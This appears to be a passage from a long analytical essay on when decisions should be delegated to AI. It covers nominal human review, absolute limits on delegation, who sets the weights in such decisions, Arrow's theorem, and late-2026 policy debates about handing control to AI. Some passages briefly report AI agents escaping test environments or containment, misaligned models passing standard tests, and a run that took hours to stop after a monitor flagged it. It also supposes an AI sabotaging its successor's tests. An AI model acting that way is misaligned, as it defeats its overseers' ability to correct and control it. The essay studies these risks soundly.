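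Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like the benefits program and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

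These rules mainly describe the conditions for a real review: authority, competence, information and awareness of bias. None of them specifies how many errors a reviewer should catch. The analysts in Anthropic's trial had the skill, authority and access to data to choose differently, yet they mostly chose what the agent favoured. An office could formally meet the conditions and still have little idea whether its caseworkers decide anything. If it planted errors in cases and recorded how many the caseworkers caught, it would have much better evidence for its own analysis and for a court.

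### Scoring an option whose review is nominal

An office should score each allocation by how its reviewers behave under their normal workload. It should measure how often the final decisions are wrong, rather than combine the program's accuracy with that of caseworkers working alone. It should count the full cost and delay of the review even if the review achieves nothing. It should count a claim as decided by a person only if that person examined it and would have decided differently if the evidence had called for it.

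If the review is entirely nominal, people decide nothing, and the option makes the same errors as the program would alone while costing more and taking longer. Letting the program decide alone, with the same right of appeal, therefore dominates it, whatever weights the board chooses. Even partly nominal review can change the ranking. If the caseworkers in option B made no more real decisions than those in option D, B's total would fall from 0.31 to 0.17, below A's 0.21.

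Complaining to the caseworker named in the signature doesn't help the claimant, because that caseworker never changes a refusal. The signature also can't meet a legal requirement for meaningful human involvement, so if the law has one, the office should exclude this option before scoring it.

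## Decisions that some hold must never be delegated

A legal requirement for meaningful human involvement rules out some options regardless of their other merits, which a weighted sum never does. In the hypothetical benefits office, a program that was fast, cheap and accurate enough would rank first under a weighted sum even if it left people no claims to decide. Anyone who holds that certain decisions must never go to a machine rejects that trade-off, and so needs another way to rank the options.

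### Ranking without trading everything

One way is to set a constraint. For example, if the office requires a person to decide at least half of all claims, only A and B remain, and B wins. C would still win if the requirement were 30%, but B would win at 31%, and it is hard to see why one more claim in a hundred should make that much difference.

A constraint can also have a threshold of harm above which it no longer applies. Suppose the board would drop its rule if keeping it led to more than 15 extra wrong decisions per 1,000 claims. B makes 80 wrong decisions and C makes 60, a difference of 20, so the board drops the rule and again chooses C. If the threshold were 25, the board would keep the rule.

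Lexical priority means that one objective always comes first and the others only break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when they share the first. If human decisions come first, A is chosen because people decide every claim, and no improvement in C's accuracy could change that. Exact ties are rare, so the other objectives would almost never affect the choice.

Finally, the board may think that human decisions can't be measured on the same scale as errors, waiting and cost, though it can trade those three against one another. C then beats D, because people decide more claims under C and it does slightly better on the other three. In every other pair, one option has more human decisions and the other does better on the rest, so the board can't rank the two.

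| Rule | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | C, D, B, A |
| A person must decide at least half of all claims | B, A (C and D excluded) |
| The same, unless it adds more than 15 wrong decisions per 1,000 | C, D, B, A |
| Human decisions have lexical priority | A, B, C, D |
| Human decisions share no scale with the rest | C above D, nothing else settled |

### Neither better, worse nor equal

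In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang to explain how this is possible. Someone can't say whether she would do better as a musician or as an accountant. If the two careers were equal, another 500 dollars a year would make accounting the better choice. But the extra money may well leave her just as undecided, in which case the careers weren't equal.

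But she may not know which is better. A board that put the price of a human decision somewhere between 500 and 1,200 euros would behave the same way. A beats C only if the price is above 805 euros, so the board still wouldn't know which was better if C were one euro cheaper. An analyst can treat both cases alike and call an option better only if it wins at every price in the range. The philosophers and their critics disagree about whether more thought could ever narrow that range to a single price.

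Chang calls such options "on a par". In her view, a person can resolve the choice by committing herself to one option, which gives her a new reason to choose it. Kozlovski concludes that people shouldn't delegate these choices to AI, because there is no right answer for data to reveal and because people who delegate them give up the power to shape who they are. He doesn't think high stakes alone are a reason to keep a decision from AI, since people already let software trade stocks and drive cars.

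This argument is more persuasive for career choices than for decisions by a public office, which can commit to a policy once and have a program apply it. One of Kozlovski's own examples is whether scarce health care should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most. A society could debate and settle that question, then delegate the individual cases, unless new cases kept raising choices nobody had foreseen.

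### Somebody has to answer for it

One argument for an absolute limit is that only a person can be responsible. When a decision takes away someone's life or freedom, the argument goes, there must be somebody whom others can fairly blame if it was wrong. This premise covers only decisions, so deaths that are nobody's fault, such as those in an earthquake, don't contradict it. An army that could kill without anyone having to answer for it would also have less reason to take care.

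The argument also assumes that the machine itself can't take the blame, which few people dispute about current systems. Retraining a program may prevent the next mistake, but it is hard to call that punishment. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), an article on international weapons talks, takes its title from this premise.

The argument then ties responsibility to control. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven based their theory of "meaningful human control" on earlier work by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that account, people are responsible for an action if it comes from their own decision-making process and that process responds to reasons. A driver who swerves during a seizure isn't responsible, because no reason could have stopped the movement.

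The last premise, that nobody controls a decision once a machine makes it, is the weakest. Developers, testers and the commander who deploys a weapon all influence what it does. Defenders of the argument reply that none of them can foresee the particular decision, especially if the system learned from data. But a commander is responsible for an artillery barrage without knowing where each shell will land, as long as she knew how widely the shells would scatter. Responsibility seems to depend on whether someone knew enough about how the machine behaves and could have limited or stopped it.

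Liu and Xu accept that people can remain responsible without constant direct control. But in high-risk uses such as surgical robots and autonomous weapons, they would allow AI only as a support tool, which is stricter than the theory requires.

### Being judged by a machine

Some people think a machine's decision can wrong the person it affects even when the decision is correct and someone is accountable for it. Christof Heyns, then a UN human rights investigator, raised this concern about lethal robots in a 2013 report. The premise is that a person about to be killed or imprisoned is owed a decision by someone who understands what they are taking away. Yet soldiers who fire at map coordinates don't think about their targets as individuals. A defender of the premise can consistently reply that they should, and that much human killing therefore wrongs its victims too. But that reply is as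 much a reason to change how people decide as to keep machines out.

The argument also assumes that machines lack this understanding. A language model can describe in detail what a prison term does to a family, so it has at least some of the relevant knowledge. Defenders reply that knowing what death or prison means requires being able to die or to care. There is no agreed test for this kind of understanding, so the premise depends on disputed views about minds.

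If delegating a decision to a machine wrongs the person it affects, that person should presumably be able to waive the objection. A defendant who expects a prejudiced judge might prefer a program, and it is hard to see how the program would wrong her if she freely chose it. One could answer that she can't waive her dignity, just as people can't sell themselves into slavery. But that argument is about what kind of society people should live in rather than what this defendant is owed.

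### Getting authority back

The irreversibility argument starts from the possibility that people will discover only later that a machine decides badly or has the wrong aims. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish AI companies' normal models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

People may discover a problem too late to take authority back, partly because an AI may act faster than they can stop it. In an incident at OpenAI that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started to review it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another 2.5 hours. An AI that helps to build its successor could also pass on its own flaws and sabotage the tests that would reveal them.

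Competition is another reason. Anthropic reports that sessions with its Claude models spend about 80% of the time waiting for human input. If a whole project spent that much time waiting, halving the wait would make it 1.7 times as fast and eliminating the wait would make it five times as fast. Removing the second half of the wait adds more speed than removing the first, so each handover makes the next one more tempting, and a company that took authority back would fall far behind its rivals.

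Most handovers can be reversed. The hypothetical office could return claims to its caseworkers next month if it had kept enough of them practised in the work. When a handover is irreversible, the argument against delegating needs one more premise, that avoiding an uncorrectable mistake is worth giving up the machine's benefits in the meantime. But waiting also does irreversible harm, because some people die whom the machine would have saved.

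Suppose a hospital is considering a program for triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need treatment. There is a 90% chance that the program would save 10 more lives a year than nurses do, and a 10% chance that it would save 50 fewer. A year of testing or use would reveal which.

| What the hospital does | Expected lives saved over ten years |
|---|---|
| Hands over triage now, permanently | 40 |
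| Tests for a year, then hands over only if the program is good | 81 |
| Hands over now, and takes triage back after a year if the program is bad | 85 |

A hospital should test a machine before permanently handing triage over to it, but if the hospital can take triage back, more people will die while it waits, for no benefit. It can reach both conclusions by comparing how many lives each choice would save, without setting an absolute limit on delegation. An absolute limit becomes more attractive when the possible loss is so large that people doubt they can put a number on it, such as humanity permanently losing control over its future.

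### A weapon, a sentence and a hospital queue

All three arguments apply to a weapon that selects people to kill. The people it kills can't appeal, and they were never asked to waive their claim. If rival armies' weapons react faster than people can, an army also can't return to human decisions without risking defeat. These arguments apply much less to a system that shoots down incoming missiles. The hardest case is a weapon that kills fewer civilians than soldiers would. A commander who understood it could answer for using it, and civilians would presumably prefer it. The remaining objections are the claim of the people it targets and the danger of an arms race, and a ban would have to justify the extra civilian deaths on those grounds.

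If a program set criminal sentences, a judge who hears appeals could take responsibility for them, and parliament could give sentencing back to judges as long as experienced ones remained. The argument that delegation wrongs the subject is stronger here. A sentence sets a number of years, but it also condemns the offender by telling them, on the community's behalf, that what they did was wrong. A program can calculate the years, but it is doubtful that it can condemn anyone. However, judges sometimes give very different sentences for similar crimes, which also fails to respect offenders as equals. A court could have a program calculate the usual range and require the judge to give reasons for going outside it.

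An absolute limit on delegation is hardest to defend in triage. Suppose tests have shown that the hospital's program saves 10 more lives a year. Its managers can answer for using it. Putting one patient ahead of another doesn't condemn anybody, and most patients would surely give up a nurse's decision for a better chance of surviving. The hospital should keep its nurses in practice in case the program fails, but that risk is no reason to ban the program. People should still choose the program's objective. The program might save more lives by putting the frailest patients last, which would settle Kozlovski's question about the worst off without any discussion.

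### Whether every constraint has a price

A decision analyst would point out that a ban on delegating triage to machines puts an implicit price on human decisions, whether or not the hospital thinks in those terms. Suppose nurses make 40,000 triage decisions a year and the ban leads to one additional death for every 4,000 of them, or ten a year. If the hospital spends up to 2 million euros to save a life elsewhere, the ban implies that having a human make each decision is worth at least 500 euros.

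A board member who insists that human decisions are beyond price can still rank options as if she had set one. In the invented benefits office, lexical priority, under which human decisions always come first, ranks the options A, B, C, D. Raising the weight on human decisions above 0.60, and shrinking the other weights in proportion, gives the same order and implies a price of just over 1,070 euros per decision.

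But a computed price doesn't show that anyone accepted the exchange. Someone who refuses 100 euros for her vote has shown only that any price she has is higher, and she may have no price. If a better program came along, someone who valued each human decision at 1,100 euros could accept it if it were accurate enough, while the board member, who gives human decisions lexical priority, never would.

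Raz gave a deeper reason for resisting the analyst's conclusion, which is that refusing to trade something for money can be part of valuing it. Somebody who would drop a friend for enough money has misunderstood friendship. This is a good defence for people who suffer the consequences of their own refusals, but a weaker one for the hospital, because its patients would suffer them. Even if the hospital rejects the idea of a price, it owes it to patients to disclose the figure of ten deaths a year, and an analyst can report those deaths without claiming that anybody values a nurse's decision at 500 euros.

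### Where these limits stood in late 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms. Liu and Xu report that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and that the phrase still has no universally accepted definition. In September 2026, a group of government experts adopted by consensus a report on its latest three years of work, according to a UN transcript.

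The treaty's 128 member states then met in Geneva in November but failed to agree to negotiate binding rules, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead. The consensus rule in effect gives every state a veto. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

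The two sides disagreed partly about whether human control is a constraint or one objective among several. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it had called for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules. Three days after the conference, ICRC president Spoljaric addressed the UN Security Council. The full title of her statement, *No weapon, technology or method of war* (2026), adds that none of these should put hostilities "beyond the limits of human control", which makes human control a constraint that can't be balanced against other objectives.

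On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails that Burnham hopes to include in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
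- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

None of these reserves any particular decision for people. Under the first guardrail, the invented office's program could decide every claim, as long as staff could notice its mistakes and stop it. Burnham's case rests mainly on irreversibility. He warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself in ways that people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling.

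Taken literally, "always" also sets a very demanding requirement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. A strict constraint would therefore stop companies from building those systems until such proof existed. The guardrails don't include a halt, so governments would have to decide how large a risk of losing control they will accept, and for what benefits.

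At AI companies, people still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues found it unclear which of these decisions companies have committed to leaving to people however capable AI becomes. Anthropic is considering a requirement for human approval of "certain decisions" as AI takes on more of its research, but hasn't said which. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising and approving the results.

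Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments draw up a general list of consequential decisions, so that companies can report in comparable terms which ones they reserve for humans. The list might include approving an expensive training run, deploying a model, weakening the oversight of AI agents, and pausing development because of a risk. They also want companies to disclose every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway. Agents with strong hacking skills have already got around restrictions that companies set to contain them.

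## Whose values should set the weights

A government that lists the decisions reserved for people relies on somebody's view of which decisions matter most. The invented benefits office has the same problem, because its weights reflect its board's view. Those weights make option C the best. A board that cared much more about cost would have let the program decide every claim, and one that cared much more about human decisions would have left them all to caseworkers.

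### The people who might choose

Decision analysts usually take the weights from whoever makes the decision and answers for it. An official who could lose her job or a court case over a bad allocation has a reason to think it through, and she knows the budget and the law. It also seems unfair to make her defend other people's priorities. But officials answer for some results much more than for others. The finance ministry sees every euro the office spends, but no accounts record that a claimant fell behind on rent during a 60-day wait. Officials may also grow close to the firm that sells the program, or hope to work for it.

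Claimants live with the results, and other people are poor at guessing what they want. In the surveys by Dong and colleagues, people who didn't claim benefits overestimated how willing claimants were to let an AI decide. Claimants might ignore the cost, since other people pay most of it. The invented office would still choose C if cost had no weight and the other weights kept their proportions. C would beat D by 0.75 to 0.58, a wider margin than before. Ignoring cost would matter if the office could prevent a few more errors by spending ten times as much, because the money would have to come from schools or from other people's benefits. Claimants may also not know the effects of a change, such as how many more errors a faster decision would bring.

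Elections give a say to everyone who pays for benefits or might one day need them, and parliament can change a law that works badly. But most voters aren't claiming benefits in a given year, so a majority could save money by giving little weight to errors that harm a minority. Constitutional rights limit this. Laws are also too general to contain many weights. The EU and UK rules on automated decisions call for human involvement but don't assign it a value, so someone other than legislators has to.

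Experts see consequences that others miss, but people who know what a wrong refusal does to a family don't necessarily know how much taxpayers should spend to prevent it. Experts can also treat a habit as a standard. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI specialists usually check whether a program treats groups fairly. They choose one or more legally protected characteristics, such as gender, and apply a popular measure, often accepting the result if one group's success rate is at least 80% of another's. Researchers have proposed 109 measures of fairness, yet nearly half of the studies on reducing unfairness rely on a single one. When 26 people without AI training did the specialists' task for a program that rates borrowers, they considered many characteristics that the law doesn't protect and set stricter limits.

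The developer often sets some of the weights before any customer is involved. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify choices that affect the public at every stage of building an AI system, including what data to collect, how to label it and what to train the system to aim for. A small number of people usually make these choices. These people understand the technical trade-offs best, and a developer can forbid harmful uses that some customers would allow. But the developer profits from sales, and its choices affect every office that buys the program. An office can't easily remove priorities that the program learned in training, whereas voters can replace a minister whose priorities they dislike.

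Finally, people could each set the weights for their own affairs, which suits cases where their preferences differ widely. In the Australian study of breast screening by Pearce and colleagues, two similar-sized groups disagreed over letting an AI read mammograms alone, so any single policy would disappoint many of them. The invented office could similarly let claimants choose between a quick decision by the program and a slower one by a caseworker. But one person's choice can affect others. Suppose caseworkers can decide 300 claims a week and 400 claimants a week choose a caseworker. After 12 weeks the backlog is 1,200 claims, and anyone who joins the queue waits four weeks, including people whose claims are too unusual for the program. Claimants without savings may also have to take the quick decision even if they would prefer a caseworker.

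Different people are best placed to set different weights. Parliament has the strongest claim to decide how much public money an avoided error is worth, because everyone pays. Claimants know best what a hearing must include to be worth waiting for. An office can let individuals choose for themselves when their choice has little effect on other people.

### Facts from experts, values from the public

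A common compromise is to have experts estimate the results of each option, and have the public or its representatives decide how much each result matters. In the invented office, statisticians would estimate that option C makes 60 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims, and the public would set the weight on errors at 0.4. This division is attractive because few claimants can estimate an error rate, and statisticians have no special authority to decide how much errors matter.

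But the experts make value judgments before anyone discusses weights. The attribute "wrong decisions" counts a wrongful refusal as being as bad as a wrongful grant. Suppose C's 60 errors are 45 wrongful refusals and 15 wrongful grants, while D's 70 are 30 refusals and 40 grants. If the office counted only refusals, D would do better than C on errors as well as on speed and cost. C would still have more human decisions, but at the board's prices that advantage is worth 45 euros per claim, compared with 106 euros for D's speed and lower cost. D would then win no matter how much weight the public gave to errors, so whoever defined the attribute would have settled the choice.

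Somebody also has to label past decisions as right or wrong before the office can test the program. The office's own senior caseworkers would probably find fewer wrongful refusals than a welfare charity would.

The choice of ranges has a similar effect. Ploug and colleagues excluded any AI that did worse than physicians from their Danish study, which probably lowered the weight respondents gave to performance. The exclusion was reasonable, but respondents had no say in it.

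The list of options matters even more. The invented board compared four allocations, and none of them involved hiring more caseworkers. In Bachmann and colleagues' process, people first decide whether to build an AI system at all, since they may conclude that the best solution doesn't involve technology. A public consultation on the weights for four allocations comes too late for people to make that decision.

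An estimate can depend on values. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must decide when they have enough evidence, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the figure of 60 errors came from a test of 500 claims, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 40 to 80, which includes D's 70. A statistician who reports only 60 has judged that this uncertainty doesn't matter much. She could instead report the range and let others decide how cautious to be.

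The compromise is still better than having claimants guess error rates or statisticians decide how bad an error is. The office can improve it by involving the public earlier, when it defines errors and draws up options. That takes more of people's time, but a panel of claimants could notice in an afternoon that "wrong decisions" combines two very different harms.

### Whether numbers hide the politics

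Some critics object to numerical weights altogether, arguing that they disguise a political conflict over who gets what as a technical calculation. A weight of 0.4 looks like something an analyst measured. People who are uncomfortable with figures stay out of the discussion, and once a supplier has built the number into software, people may never debate it again. The British tool for animal diseases that Montibeller described supports the critics' argument, because its equal weights concealed what officials thought.

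Defenders reply that people who decide without numbers also make trade-offs, which are harder to see. Choosing B over C in the invented office, as Bara's table recommends, implies valuing each extra human decision at more than 1,070 euros, but nobody filling in the table would see that figure.

Explicit numbers also let outsiders notice mistakes. In 1990 a commission in Oregon ranked medical treatments by cost-effectiveness to decide which ones public insurance should cover. Its first list put some dental work above surgery for appendicitis. This was so plainly unacceptable that the commission changed its method. If officials had made the same trade-offs case by case, people might have taken years to see the pattern.

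The defenders are right only if the office publishes its numbers in terms that people can debate. Few claimants could object to a weight of 0.4 on errors, but many would have a view on spending 11,300 euros to avoid one wrong decision.

Leaving a number unsettled can also be useful. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out that people who disagree about principles can often agree on a particular outcome. Suppose half the board thinks a human decision is worth 50 euros and the other half thinks it is worth 500. If the other prices stay the same, C is the best option at both figures, so making the board agree on one would prolong the argument without changing the choice.

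### When affected people write the criteria

Involving the public earlier works only if people without training can turn their sense of fairness into something an office can check. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, tried this with 18 people who had no AI training, 12 of whom had successfully applied for a loan. The participants assessed a program that predicted whether someone was a good credit risk from 20 facts, such as their savings and age. Its predictions were right 76% of the time.

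Each session took about 95 minutes. Participants first explained in their own words what fairness meant to them. The researchers then showed them eight standard measures of fairness, and participants built their own criteria with an on-screen tool or described them for the researchers to program. Participants also set how much unfairness they would accept and saw whether the credit program passed.

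They produced 47 criteria, between one and five each:

| Type of criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A standard measure | 15 | Among people who are good risks, the program recognises unskilled workers as often as others |
| Several standard measures combined | 8 | Changing a person's gender never changes the rating, and men and women get good ratings equally often |
| A new measure of results | 6 | Foreign and other workers who are bad risks, and want a short loan, are equally likely to get a good rating |
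| A rule about how the program decides | 18 | Developers leave gender, foreign-worker status and telephone out of the training data |

Only 2 of the 15 criteria in the first row were about age or gender, the characteristics specialists usually check. Most participants would accept no more than 20% unfairness on their chosen measures. Thirteen participants also made rules for combining their criteria. Eight required a certain number of criteria to pass, including two who required all, and the other five required only their top few to pass.

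So people can write usable criteria with help. But most of what the participants wrote works as a constraint, and an office would still need weights. The tool let them give the parts of a combined criterion different weights, yet in all eight cases they required every part to pass. They may have been strict because they didn't have to accept more mistaken ratings or fewer loans in exchange for a tighter limit.

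The criteria also conflicted. Nine participants wanted developers to leave certain facts out of the program, while eight would have allowed some facts in if those facts had little or no influence. Leaving gender out may not produce the equal treatment people want, because a person's job and other facts can partly reveal their gender. Luo and colleagues recruited a small group through a university, so another group might well choose differently. An office that held such sessions should then show participants what would be lost by applying each criterion and let them revise it.

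### Deciding who decides

Before a group can set the weights, someone has to choose the group. Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that some groups may deserve more influence than others at certain stages, and they propose settling this democratically too, for instance through a council that deliberates with expert advice. But someone has to select the council and its experts. Political theorists call a version of this the boundary problem. People can't vote on who should have a vote until someone has decided who may take part in that vote. In the invented office, a council of current claimants would leave out people who decided not to apply after hearing about the 60-day wait.

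*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by the philosopher Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, argues for finding principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, instead of looking for the one true morality. It considers three ways to find them. People might already agree on some principles, such as human rights. They might choose principles without knowing their own position in society, behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance. Or they might combine their views through a fair procedure, such as a vote.

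One answer to Gabriel is that principles everyone accepts are usually too general to determine a weight. The invented office's board and claimants could all agree that people have a right to a fair hearing but disagree about whether that requires a caseworker.

The veil of ignorance doesn't lead everyone to the same rule either. The economist John Harsanyi thought people behind it would choose whatever was best on average, but Rawls thought they would protect whoever ended up worst off. A follower of Harsanyi might accept C because it makes the fewest errors, while a follower of Rawls would first ask how long a wrongly refused claimant goes without money, however few such people there are.

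In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues asked participants to decide how an AI assistant should help a group gather resources. Participants who didn't know whether they would start with an advantage more often chose to have it help the worst off than those who did. This supports Rawls's prediction, but only in a simple game with low stakes.

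People also disagree about which procedures are fair, so Gabriel's approach doesn't end the regress. It may narrow the disagreement, since people regularly accept the results of elections they lost. The invented office would start from the authority parliament has given it. It could publish who chose the weights, let people who were left out challenge them, and hold a review every two years. A poor choice of decision-maker does much less harm if others can replace her later, which might not be possible with a very capable AI.

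### The quarrel of November 2026

In late November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should give such an AI power over society. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, argued against this after an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, produced with the company's Claude model. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote, as quoted in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026). Wang found it hard to imagine people controlling an AI 1,000 times smarter than they are, but he considered it lazy to treat superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as inevitable.

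Three days later, Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Mills's sources said a common view at Anthropic was that people should give up "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. Some employees reportedly agreed that people will, and in many cases should, hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

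Mills presents the argument that once an AI has clearly shown it can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide would be irrational or even unethical. Supporters of such a handover compare it to self-driving cars, which people should use if they prove safer than human drivers. The comparison is persuasive where people agree on what counts as better, as nearly everyone does about road deaths, but it is much weaker for taxes or war. Nobody can tell from a track record whether an AI sets taxes better than a parliament until someone has decided how to weigh growth against equality. A supporter could reply that an AI might learn what people value and balance those values more faithfully than politicians do. People would then still set the weights, but only as long as they could correct the AI when it misunderstood them.

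Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, which would be wrong even if autocrats decided faster.

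Amodei also distinguished governing from doing a task. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", but had a mixed view of letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

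The report and the denial conflict less than the headlines suggest. Mills described a view held by some employees, whereas Amodei spoke for himself. She also quoted a February interview in which he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. That fits his distinction if he meant tasks like driving. He had also said that people should stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions than AI.

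Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to reconcile with his denial. It describes an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Dividing up a society's income is surely governing, although Amodei presented this as only one possibility and suggested that the AI's judgments could derive from human values. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

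Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier in the month that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Like Amodei, he called a handover a "terrible idea". On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI also says it paused training of its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. But Altman and Brockman didn't propose a first limit or say who would check that companies kept to it. They left it to society to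 decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

Some observers doubt that any company has an alternative to a handover of control to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says the industry has a "silent consensus" that AI will take control of institutions. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good. An employee of a leading AI company told Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, that being ruled by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other outcome once superintelligence existed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, concludes that every plan he knows of is a handover or at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

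People could also lose control without anyone deciding to hand it over. By Amodei's distinction, the invented office's program is merely doing a task if it decides every claim using weights the board sets. Suppose it later starts suggesting new weights, these work well, and after a few years the board approves them without discussion. The board would still have formal authority over the weights, but the program would have the real authority. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what AI models do. The board might pass that test because it could look up every decision the program had made, yet still have no view of its own about how bad a wrong decision is.

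## Combining the weights of people who disagree

Once the invented benefits office has settled who gets a say, it may have several sets of weights to combine into one decision. Suppose it consults three groups. Claimants care most about having a person decide. The agency that runs the office uses its board's weights. The finance ministry cares about cost, but also about human decisions, because the minister has promised voters to keep them. The table applies each group's weights to the four options scored earlier, which range from caseworkers deciding every claim (A) to the program deciding every claim (D).

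| | Claimants | Agency | Finance ministry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on errors | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Weight on waiting | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Weight on cost | 0 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Weight on human decisions | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Total for A | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Total for B | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Total for C | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
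| Total for D | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

If each group has one vote, A beats C because claimants and the ministry prefer it. C beats D with the votes of claimants and the agency, and D beats A with the votes of the agency and the ministry. Each of these three options loses to another, so whoever sets the order of voting can choose the winner. If the groups vote first on A against C, and then on the winner against D, D wins. Starting with C against D leads to A, and starting with D against A leads to C.

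Averaging the weights selects C. Giving each group a veto over any change keeps A, the present arrangement, because claimants prefer it to every alternative. The outcome therefore depends on the rule for combining the weights, even when each group's weights stay the same.

### What Arrow proved

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed around 1950 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that take everyone's ranking of three or more options and return one ranking for the group, and asked for five things:

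- The rule works for any combination of rankings.
- The group's ranking is complete and consistent, so if A is above C and C is above D, A is above D.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

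Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can meet all five conditions. Majority voting fails on consistency. The Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, fails on independence. In the invented office, where the four places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, A, C and D tie at 5 points each. If the ministry came to prefer B to C, C would drop to 4 points and fall behind A, although nobody had changed their mind about how A compares with C.

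Groups can avoid the theorem's result if their preferences follow a simple enough pattern. The options here run from least to most automated. If each group liked options less the further they were from its favourite on this scale, the three groups' votes could never form a circle. The ministry breaks this pattern because it prefers both the least and the most automated options to C.

The other way around Arrow's theorem is to use more information than rankings. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) notes that the theorem applies when one person's welfare can't be compared with another's, and that Amartya Sen showed the limitation changes once some comparisons are allowed. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, borrow an example of why such comparisons are useful. Four of five kindergarten children prefer x, which gives each of them 1,001 toys, to y, which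 gives each of them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that y would cure. The rankings record only that four children prefer x and one prefers y, so a rule based on rankings alone can't take the illness into account.

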